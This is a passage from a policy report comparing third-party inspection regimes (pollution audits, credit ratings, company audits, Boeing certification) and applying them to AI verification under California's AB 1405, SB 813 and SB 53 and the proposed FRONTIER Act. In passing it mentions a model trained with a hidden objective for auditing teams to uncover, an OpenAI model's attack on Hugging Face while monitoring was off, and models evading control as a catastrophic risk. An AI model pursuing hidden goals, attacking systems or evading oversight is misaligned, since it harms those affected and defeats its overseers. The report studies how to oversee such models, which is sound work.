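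The researchers introduced the new rules as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately. We therefore don't know how much of the improvement came from any single rule. A rough model shows why the rules might depend on one another. An auditor does better by reporting honestly only if

pD > c + fV.

Here p is the chance that someone exposes a false report, and D is what the auditor then loses. On the other side, c is the money the auditor saves by inventing readings instead of taking them, f is the chance that the client drops the auditor over an honest but unfavourable report, and V is the value of that client's future business.

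Under the old rules, p was close to zero and f was high. Random assignment and the central pool reduced f to roughly zero, and back-checks raised p. The higher fee and the bonus raised D by giving auditors more to lose. Duflo and colleagues estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than not measuring at all. If f is zero and a false report has a 20% chance of exposure, honesty pays only when exposure costs the auditor more than 130,000 rupees (26,000 ÷ 0.2), which is about the fee for three plants.

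In this model, auditors paid from a central pool without back-checks could keep the money and skip the measurements. If they were back-checked but not randomly assigned, they would still have a reason to please the client. Duflo and colleagues make a similar argument, but their experiment could not test it. They have weaker evidence that the bonus helped. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new rules jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But the bonus started at the same time for every auditor in the scheme, so something else might have caused the jump.

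The new rules cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the back-checkers might start colluding with the auditors over a longer period.

### Who paid for credit ratings

A credit rating estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors once paid for ratings, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. When only Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's, but only for bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit.

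Higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they started charging issuers. One possible reason is that a company shares more information with an agency it has hired. People argue for letting AI developers invite evaluators in for the same reason. Having issuers pay may have been a good trade-off for ordinary corporate bonds in the 1970s.

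The arrangement failed badly when banks began to sell securities built from bundles of risky home loans. Some investors, such as pension funds, could not hold anything below a certain grade, so the banks needed good ratings. The three largest agencies doubled their revenue between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion a year, according to *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010), from a Senate hearing on the agencies. One S&P analyst complained in an email that the agency could have released a new ratings model months earlier if it had not had to "massage" its figures for risky loans to protect its market share. More than 90% of the AAA ratings on securities made from subprime loans in 2006 and 2007 later fell to junk status.

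Banks could influence a rating without buying it. Bankers pressed rating agencies to remove analysts who resisted them, and the agencies sometimes took such analysts off deals. Moody's told one bank that its analysis was independent of its fees, and it may have believed this. Froeba (2010), a former Moody's executive, testified that colleagues had lost their jobs for describing risks accurately. He cited a newspaper report that one manager had quadrupled the agency's share of the mortgage securities market by replacing nearly all the group's analysts with people willing to use a new method. A client can similarly influence the findings of an inspection firm that seems independent by influencing which of its staff keep their jobs.

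The agencies also made mistakes because they had little data on how the new kinds of loan would perform, and independent analysts would have made some of the same ones. But independent analysts would have had less reason to persist in them. S&P revised one of its models in 2005, then delayed using the new version for more than a year because it expected the change to require downgrades.

### Why changing the payer is not enough

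Making investors pay for ratings again would also create a conflict of interest, because investors who already own a bond want its rating to stay high. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports evidence that agencies paid by investors lean towards their clients' positions, though less so when sophisticated investors own the company being rated. Similarly, an evaluator funded by donors who are worried about AI could have a reason to find danger.

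Making the inspector a public agency does not remove the problem. The Office of Thrift Supervision was the main federal regulator of Washington Mutual, a bank that failed in 2008. It recorded nearly 500 serious deficiencies at the bank in five years but did not consider enforcement action until the bank began losing substantial sums. The bank supplied 15% of the agency's budget, and the agency's director called it a "constituent", according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (*Senate Investigations Subcommittee Releases Levin-Coburn Report On the Financial Crisis*, 2011). The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, said that the government had let financial firms choose their regulators, which led to "a race to the weakest supervisor".

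The Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's main reform after the financial crisis, did little to change the credit rating agencies' conflict of interest, according to Insurance Journal (2011). *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) still treats payment by issuers as a concern because it distorts ratings when agencies don't sufficiently fear losing their reputation or paying a penalty.

### Inspecting the auditors after Enron

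Congress went further in reforming company audits. Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than auditing. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite the case as a warning in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, arguing that Andersen ignored problems rather than risk upsetting a valuable client.

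In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It also required independent directors, not executives, to choose the auditor, though the company still pays. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, wanted companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it.

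The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit listed companies, inspects auditors' work and fines them for breaches. Before that, accounting firms reviewed one another. Listed companies fund the board through compulsory fees, so none of them can punish it by switching to another inspector. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget.

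Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, studied the effects of the new oversight, using the fact that it reached different companies at different times. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings news once its auditor came under the oversight, which suggests that they trusted the numbers more. This doesn't show that the numbers were more accurate, but according to Audit Analytics' *The PCAOB’s Effect on Auditor Market Share*, research overall suggests that the inspections also improved audit quality.

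These findings help answer the question the Gujarat experiment left open. Inspections mainly raised p, the chance of exposing bad work, while the company continued to pay the auditor. Inspecting auditors therefore seems to help even without changing who pays them, at least where the overseer can fine an auditor or put it out of business.

### How Boeing came to certify its own aircraft

US law has long allowed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to delegate inspections and tests to qualified private people. The FAA does not have the staff to examine every part of an airliner, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. For decades, the FAA appointed the Boeing engineers who did this work, and they answered to the agency even though Boeing paid their salaries. Under a programme that Boeing joined in 2009, the company still paid these engineers, but it also selected them, and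 they reported to its own managers.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its new flight-control software, MCAS, could push the nose down without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and lack of openness, as well as "regulatory capture" at the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of the representatives who responded perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

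Important facts about MCAS never reached the people at the FAA who needed them. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test. Some Boeing representatives also raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but did not pass them on to the agency. The committee found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical, which helped the company avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training, Good Morning America reported.

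The Transportation Department's inspector general also reported that Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful in 2016 but did not submit certification documents to the FAA explaining the change. The agency's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee thought this made matters worse, since two planes of a compliant design had crashed in less than five months. Better inspectors might have found the simulator result, but the rules would still have allowed this design.

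The FAA might not have done better by certifying everything itself. American airlines had an excellent safety record under delegation, and a committee appointed by the transportation secretary recommended improving the system rather than scrapping it. FAA managers had also overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, so government inspectors could come under pressure too.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer selects to act as the FAA's representatives, and assign them advisers at the agency. Managers who interfere with the representatives' work can face civil penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.

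The reform reduced Boeing's control over who its representatives are more than its control over their careers. Boeing still employs and pays them. In February 2024 an expert panel set up under the Act found that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings.

### Four choices in designing an inspection

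These cases suggest four questions about any inspection: who selects the inspector, who pays them, who can dismiss them, and who checks their work. Dismissal includes not rehiring the firm or, for AI evaluators, denying them access to the next model.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who checks the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The plant | The regulator, in theory |
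| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool | The researchers and the regulator | Engineering colleges |
| Credit ratings before 2008 | The issuer | The issuer | The issuer | Almost nobody |
| US company audits since 2002 | Independent directors | The company | Independent directors | The oversight board |
| Boeing's representatives, 2009 to 2020 | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA |
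| AI evaluators working by consent | The developer | Varies | The developer, by refusing access | No official body |
| Proposed AI Assessment Fund | The fund | The fund, with developers' money | The fund, though developers could refuse access | Accreditation bodies, eventually |

The last row is Koivula and Tlaie's proposal, in which developers would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the initial money, and an independent nonprofit would run the fund. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so a company that spent $100 billion would owe $50 million. Assessors would move to a different company after a set period and would have a protected channel for reporting interference.

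The fund would weaken the link between an assessor's findings and its income. In the model, it would lower f, the chance that an assessor loses future work because of an honest but unfavourable report. It would also help good assessors that can't afford to work unpaid and don't want to take a developer's money.

But paying an assessor doesn't ensure that the developer will let it in. In Gujarat, plants had to accept an auditor because a court had made audits compulsory, and the regulator could cut off electricity to a plant that failed to submit one. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer could turn away the fund's assessor or give it too little access to do the job. So f would fall but not to zero, and an assessor would still have some reason to avoid a reputation for being difficult.

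A developer could also stop contributing. If five companies contributed equally, each would supply 20% of the money, more than the share Washington Mutual supplied to its regulator. A large contributor might get gentler treatment without threatening to leave. A compulsory levy, like the one that funds the audit oversight board, would protect the fund from this, but would need a law. A licensing scheme like the one in the FRONTIER Act would not by itself solve the problem if developers could still choose and pay the licensed verifiers.

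Random assignment would also be harder than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms were available in the first year and all did much the same job. AI assessors are scarcer and more specialised, and a group that tests a model's knowledge of biology can't simply replace one that looks for deception. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to understand a client. For AI, the fund could assign a suitable assessor for two or three years, long enough to learn a developer's systems, and then move it to another developer.

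### Pollution can be measured, and AI risk often cannot

The Gujarat reform depended on a fairly reliable measurement to compare with the auditor's. The limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and back-checkers could measure the same chimney a few days later with the same equipment. If an auditor consistently reported much lower figures than the back-checkers did, the researchers could reduce its pay without judging its reasoning.

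For catastrophic AI risk, there is usually no measured figure to check an assessor's estimate against. Suppose one assessor puts the chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe this year at 1%, and another puts it at 0.01%. Under both estimates, a catastrophe is unlikely, so a year without one does little to show who was right. A second team could repeat the assessment, but a different result might reflect a reasonable difference in judgement rather than poor work by the first team.

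Credit ratings are somewhat closer to AI in this respect, because the agencies had little data on the new mortgages. But borrowers started to default within a few years, which showed that the ratings were wrong. With AI, comparable evidence might come only from a catastrophe.

Pooled funding would reduce an assessor's temptation to flatter a developer, but the assessor could still save money by doing shallow work. If nobody can recognise a bad assessment, the chance of being caught is close to zero, and threatening the assessor with a large loss has little effect. This weakens the case for relying on pooled funding alone.

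Some of what assessors check is easier to verify than an estimate of the risk of catastrophe. A back-checker could find out whether a developer ran the tests it promised, gave the assessor the agreed time and kept its monitoring switched on. OpenAI's monitoring was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and a surprise visit might have revealed this. A fund could start by paying for these audits, since random back-checks would work much as they did in Gujarat.

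The fund could test assessors' judgements about the models themselves by creating cases where it knows the answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical contract in which an employer randomly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. Anthropic researchers tried a version of this in 2025 by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a fourth that could only query the model failed. The fund could plant similar flaws, rehire only assessors who found enough of them, and use the results to argue for deeper access. This would expose lazy assessors, but not those who miss kinds of danger that nobody has thought to plant.

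## Private verifiers licensed by government in California and the FRONTIER Act

In September 2026, California passed two laws that determine who may work as an AI auditor and who can take that job away from them, as existing laws do for accountants and aircraft inspectors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further by requiring the largest developers to hire a verifier. The California laws and the bill both rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or credentials to check developers' safety measures. A government can revoke a licence it has granted, which gives it a power over verifiers that it doesn't have over evaluators like METR. But under both schemes, as they stand, the developer picks and pays the verifier.

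### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed an arrangement of this kind in 2019 and called it a regulatory market. The government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators devise their own methods and compete for clients. The government supervises them and withdraws the licence of any that fails to deliver the outcome.

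Hadfield and Clark argued that legislatures and public agencies lack the expertise to turn the public's demands into technical rules for AI, and that self-regulation doesn't hold companies to those demands. A private regulator could replace an outdated test in a week, without waiting for a vote.

Their example of commercial drones shows why the idea is attractive. Suppose a government allows one crash per 100,000 flights. One regulator studies its clients' flight logs, and another attacks its clients' navigation software to find weaknesses. After a year, the government counts the crashes. The second regulator loses its licence if its clients crashed three times as often as allowed. A drone company would therefore struggle to find a lenient regulator that stayed in business.

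Catastrophic AI risk has no equivalent of the crash count, so the government would have to judge verifiers by their methods and staff, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to supply.

### Who may audit in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both of California's laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From 1 January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A group that tests whether a model can help build a weapon, but doesn't check legal compliance, apparently won't have to register.

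Registration mostly requires disclosure. Auditors give the agency their certifications, a description of their services and the procedures they follow, and the agency publishes this information with a notice that it isn't endorsing them. AB 1405 requires audit teams to be competent but doesn't require the agency to check their competence before registering an auditor.

The independence rules are more demanding. An auditor may accept reasonable pay from the company it audits, but may not have any other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It can't audit a system it helped design or run. It also can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the company in the past 12 months.

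Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking one for a year afterwards. The enacted text lets an auditor join the company the day after signing the report, which gives auditors who hope to work there a reason to report favourably.

The auditor gives the company a report that must describe any deficiencies, suggest fixes where appropriate and disclose gaps in the auditor's access. AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. The agency can remove an auditor from the registry for a violation, after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and can refer the case to the attorney general. Anyone may report misconduct, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do. Since outsiders won't normally see the reports, most useful complaints will probably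 have to come from inside the audit firm or its client.

### What an IVO is, and why a developer might hire one

The other law, SB 813, creates a higher tier. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency can designate as an IVO an auditor that has demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants submit their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and are independent of the companies they assess in operations and management. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but no payment may depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation.

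SB 813 lacks two essential parts of a regulatory market. It doesn't define how safe a model has to be. The agency will consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and will identify existing standards, but the law sets no outcome that IVOs must achieve. An earlier version, which the California State Assembly analysed in committee, provided for assessments against an "advanced safety standard" and for a state AI Standards and Safety Commission, but the enacted law has no commission.

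SB 813 also doesn't require developers to engage an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California, and the office of the law's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

An audit may help a developer in court. If someone sues over harm that an AI model caused, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A law firm writing on Mondaq calls the exact meaning of this unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

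A rough calculation suggests how much that is worth. Suppose a hospital sues a developer for $50 million, and an audit reduces the developer's chance of losing from 40% to 35%. The audit saves an expected $2.5 million. If the developer has only a 10% chance of facing such a suit this year, the expected saving falls to $250,000, which doesn't justify a $2 million audit on its own. A company that expects many lawsuits would gain more. The incentive is therefore stronger for frequent, ordinary harms than for a rare catastrophe, which might also bankrupt the developer before it paid the full damages.

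An audit could also hurt the developer if it found a serious flaw and the company ignored it, because a plaintiff who obtained the report could use it to show that the company knew. This gives developers a reason to fix flaws, but it may also discourage them from commissioning audits. Investors may push them to do so anyway, since the Mondaq analysis advises investors to ask further questions about companies with no audit record.

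### Newsom's order and the panel that followed

On 18 September Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which moved the deadline for publishing IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 1 December 2027 as the new date for the auditor registry, 13 months earlier than before. The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029.

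The order also asked state agencies and outside experts to study stronger measures. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, one proposal was to make frontier developers host an IVO in their labs for regular audits. Another would have IVOs verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers already file under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models. An on-site IVO would work much as METR does at Anthropic, except that the developer couldn't ask it to leave altogether. The order required only a study of these ideas and of an emergency "kill switch" for dangerous models.

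Newsom released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. Hadfield was one of the four experts on the panel. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the panel wants the state, rather than companies, to set baseline standards for every AI company and to require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. These proposals would fill two gaps in SB 813, which doesn't set the outcomes companies must meet or require them to hire a verifier.

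The panel also wants California to license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, as the researchers did in Gujarat. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that developers will keep working with them.

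Most of this needs new legislation. California's lawmakers return on 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
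| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year |
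| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Keep a licensed IVO |

The upper tiers depend on revenue as well as spending, so an independent startup that spent $20 billion on a powerful model before selling anything would need neither a framework nor a verifier. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

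In the yearly audit, an auditor checks whether a developer followed its own framework. A developer could make that audit easier to pass by weakening the framework, as long as it still met the department's minimum requirements. It would have to publish a justification for any material change within 30 days, much as California already requires. The IVO assesses whether the framework itself is good enough, along with the developer's governance, monitoring and response to the risks it finds. A very large developer that deleted a costly safeguard would therefore still have to satisfy the IVO that its remaining protections were adequate. The IVO's assessment also covers models that the developer uses only internally.

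### The standard of adequate mitigation

The IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

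One natural way to apply this is to compare expected benefits with expected losses. Suppose a model should bring $100 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. Two competent verifiers could easily put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 10%. The first would calculate an expected loss of $20 billion and pass the model, while the second would calculate $200 billion and fail it.

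The standard also becomes more permissive as models become more useful. If the same model were expected to produce $300 billion in benefits, it would pass despite a 10% chance of a $2 trillion catastrophe. The definition doesn't exclude the developer's profits from the benefits, and it treats harm to people who never agreed to the risk like any other cost. A fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe would apply regardless of the benefits, though it might block a model whose benefits justified a slightly higher risk.

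### How verifiers would get and lose a licence

The Secretary of Commerce would appoint an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license the IVOs. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, how it will keep them up to date, how it will recommend and check repairs, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding the applicant independent of the AI industry and every element of its plan adequate. In practice, much of the standard would therefore consist of the plans that the Under Secretary approves.

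The bill also requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence for conduct such as having a misleading plan, departing from its plan or losing its independence. An IVO would also lose its licence if its methods became obsolete, or if a model it had verified failed to achieve acceptable mitigation. In the last case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, but the developer had ignored it. This gives verifiers good reason to document the problems they find.

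Verifiers would otherwise face little legal risk. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The victim would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had met its obligations under the law couldn't be guilty of such misconduct. The bill forbids IVOs to knowingly make misstatements in their reports but sets no fine for doing so. Some protection is probably necessary, because few small organisations could insure themselves against a claim for billions of dollars. But with this protection, keeping verifiers honest would depend almost entirely on the licence.

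The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have to retain an IVO starting one year after the first IVO with capacity was licensed. If the rules took the full 180 days and that licence came three months later, compulsory verification would begin about 21 months after enactment.

### One failed assessment

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is law, and a very large developer earns $20 billion a year from its models. The developer's IVO finds that one model already in use has inadequate safeguards against biological weapons. The IVO wants the developer to block a group of requests until it has better safeguards.

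1. On 1 March the IVO sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't withhold it from the government.
2. By 15 March the developer must tell the IVO in writing what it will do. It offers more monitoring but refuses to block the requests.
3. By 22 March the IVO must give a signed opinion on this response. It concludes that monitoring isn't enough.
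4. By 31 March the developer must send that opinion to the Under Secretary with a summary of the findings, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

On 1 April the model is still in use. The developer would owe up to $1 million a day for each violation if it had refused to hire an IVO, denied it access or withheld a report. But it has met those requirements, and the penalties in this part of the bill don't cover a failure to follow the IVO's advice. The Commerce Department could narrow this gap through the licensing rules, which must address when corrective action is mandatory, but the list of punishable violations doesn't mention those rules. Even a penalty of $1 million a day would be less than 2% of this developer's daily revenue of about $55 million.

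The IVO's one stronger option is to determine that the failure poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". If it did so on 1 March, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce by 4 March. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order to suspend the model. Normally the Secretary would first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could act without notice if the danger was too urgent. If the developer received the order on 8 March, it would take effect immediately and last until 22 April at the latest. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing before the Secretary or a designated officer. Courts couldn't review the provisional order at this stage, except on constitutional grounds.

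To keep the model offline after that, the Secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. A federal court in Washington could overturn the order as arbitrary or unlawful. Anyone who breached either kind of order would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a wilful breach could bring ten years in prison.

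The Secretary can stop the model, but neither the IVO nor the Under Secretary can. The Under Secretary can ask for further assessments, and the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need their agreement. The bill also makes the Secretary's orders the only means by which any federal official, including the President, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This protects developers from improvised orders, but if the Secretary decides to do nothing, perhaps because the developer is a political ally, no other federal official can act on that ground.

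How often the Secretary could act depends on the bill's odd definition of an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so a present risk counts even if the catastrophe isn't close. On that reading, almost any model that poses a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe today would qualify, including the one in this example. A court might insist on a narrower meaning. If it didn't, the Secretary would have wide power both to stop dangerous models and to harass their makers.

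### State law and the bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect children, set terms for their own purchases of AI, and apply general laws that don't target developers.

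California's two new laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, might survive because AB 1405 imposes duties on auditors and SB 813 imposes none on developers. The panel's proposal to make verification compulsory almost certainly wouldn't survive. SB 53 is also at risk because it requires disclosure and incident reports, although developers and states could dispute whether "new" obligations include those already in force. A weak federal system could therefore leave developers with less oversight than California was planning.

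States would keep some role in enforcement. A state attorney general who opted in would receive the IVOs' reports and could sue for penalties if the federal government didn't. This is a useful safeguard against an administration that is reluctant to sue AI companies, but states couldn't issue the Secretary's emergency orders.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and by September it had gone no further. If it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors would have to introduce it again.

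### Who should set the standard

Andrew Freedman's nonprofit Fathom supports both schemes. It sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. In its statement on the FRONTIER Act, Fathom praises combining one public standard with competing verifiers who can improve their methods. Freedman argues that trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law.

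Keller Scholl, a critic of this approach, warns that developers will shop for lenient verifiers. They would succeed when the condition for an auditor's honesty from the Gujarat case, pD > c + fV, does not hold.

Suppose, using invented figures, that losing its licence would cost a verifier $60 million (D) and that a lenient assessment has a 10% chance of exposure (p). Leniency then has an expected cost of $6 million. An honest assessment forgoes the $2 million (c) that shallow work would save, and has a 50% chance (f) of losing a client worth $20 million (V), an expected loss of $10 million. Honesty therefore costs the verifier $12 million, twice as much as leniency, which is the situation Scholl warned about.

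Either of two changes would reverse this. If the government assigned verifiers, as California's panel suggested, f would fall to about zero, and honesty would cost only the $2 million. If developers still chose their verifiers but the government raised the chance of exposure to 25%, leniency would cost $15 million. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order a licensed IVO to reproduce another's findings, which could raise that chance. But the bill doesn't require such checks, and a second opinion about a rare catastrophe is far less decisive than a second measurement of a chimney's emissions. Assignment looks like the safer choice because it works even when bad assessments are hard to detect.

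Neither change settles how much risk is acceptable. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, and the signatories of a September 2026 coalition letter want the government to set the rules. Under the FRONTIER Act, one IVO might fail a model that raised an amateur's chance of making a toxin from 1% to 3%, while another tolerated a rise to 10%. If both verifiers' plans were approved, a developer could choose the more lenient one, even if both verifiers were honest. A government limit of 3% would stop developers from choosing a verifier for its looser limit.

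Freedman's objection applies to a limit that Congress writes into a statute. It has less force against an agency's rules, which are easier to change, and the bill already requires the Under Secretary to review the requirements for frameworks every year. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for the IVOs' assessments, and could use them to impose detailed limits or could leave nearly everything to the verifiers. The same statute could therefore produce either side's preferred system.

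The harder problem is whether the government would know enough to choose good limits. If officials based a limit on the wrong danger, every verifier would have to apply it, whereas competing verifiers might make different mistakes. California's panel would have the state set a baseline that draws on national and international standards, and verifiers could test for more than the baseline but not less. That keeps some of the variety Fathom wants, though it works only for dangers that officials can specify in advance. OpenAI, which the verifiers would inspect, is also trying to influence what they test for and has proposed its own blueprint.

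A proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, would replace the competing verifiers with a compulsory industry body under government supervision. Its model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that most American brokerage firms must join to do business with the public. FINRA writes rules for its members, examines them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve most of FINRA's rule changes and can overturn its penalties.

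Such a body would be the only one, so developers could not shop around. It would also bind companies that would never join a voluntary association. The government would have to approve changes to the rules, so no developer could revise them alone when they became expensive.

But FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and a body for frontier developers might have half a dozen. If two of them threatened to withhold cooperation or staff, the body's managers would find it hard to resist, and no member would have an obvious reason to defend a rule that burdened them all. Filling most of the board with people from outside the industry and funding the body through a levy fixed by law would help. The supervising agency would also need enough engineers of its own to recognise when all the members agreed on a rule because it was easy to meet.

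## California's SB 53 and the suit against OpenAI

Since January 2026, SB 53 has let California fine large developers that break their own safety frameworks, but the state does not yet require developers to hire a verifier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its models' attack on Hugging Face, but it based the case on much older laws.

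### A duty to follow one's own framework

SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose revenue, including affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment, the theft of model weights and the risks of models that only the company's own staff use.

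The developer describes how it "approaches" each subject. The statute sets no threshold or minimum safeguard. A company that promised to consult outside assessors whenever it saw fit would probably meet the requirement to address outside assessment.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. It must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of making a material change, but the statute doesn't clearly require it to wait before acting on the new version. It could delete a testing requirement on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the deletion on 31 March. The attorney general could argue that the old text still applied on 2 March because it was the published version, but the statute doesn't settle this. Requiring 30 days' notice before a change took effect would impose the kind of delay that Kydland and Prescott recommended.

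No state inspector checks whether developers comply. Developers send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks. Otherwise the state depends heavily on employees who report problems.

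SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger. If such an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the law protects only reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, and not reports to outside evaluators. Tomek Korbak, who believes OpenAI dismissed him over his communications with METR, would apparently have had to take the same information to the attorney general to be protected.

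### What a fine of $1 million changes

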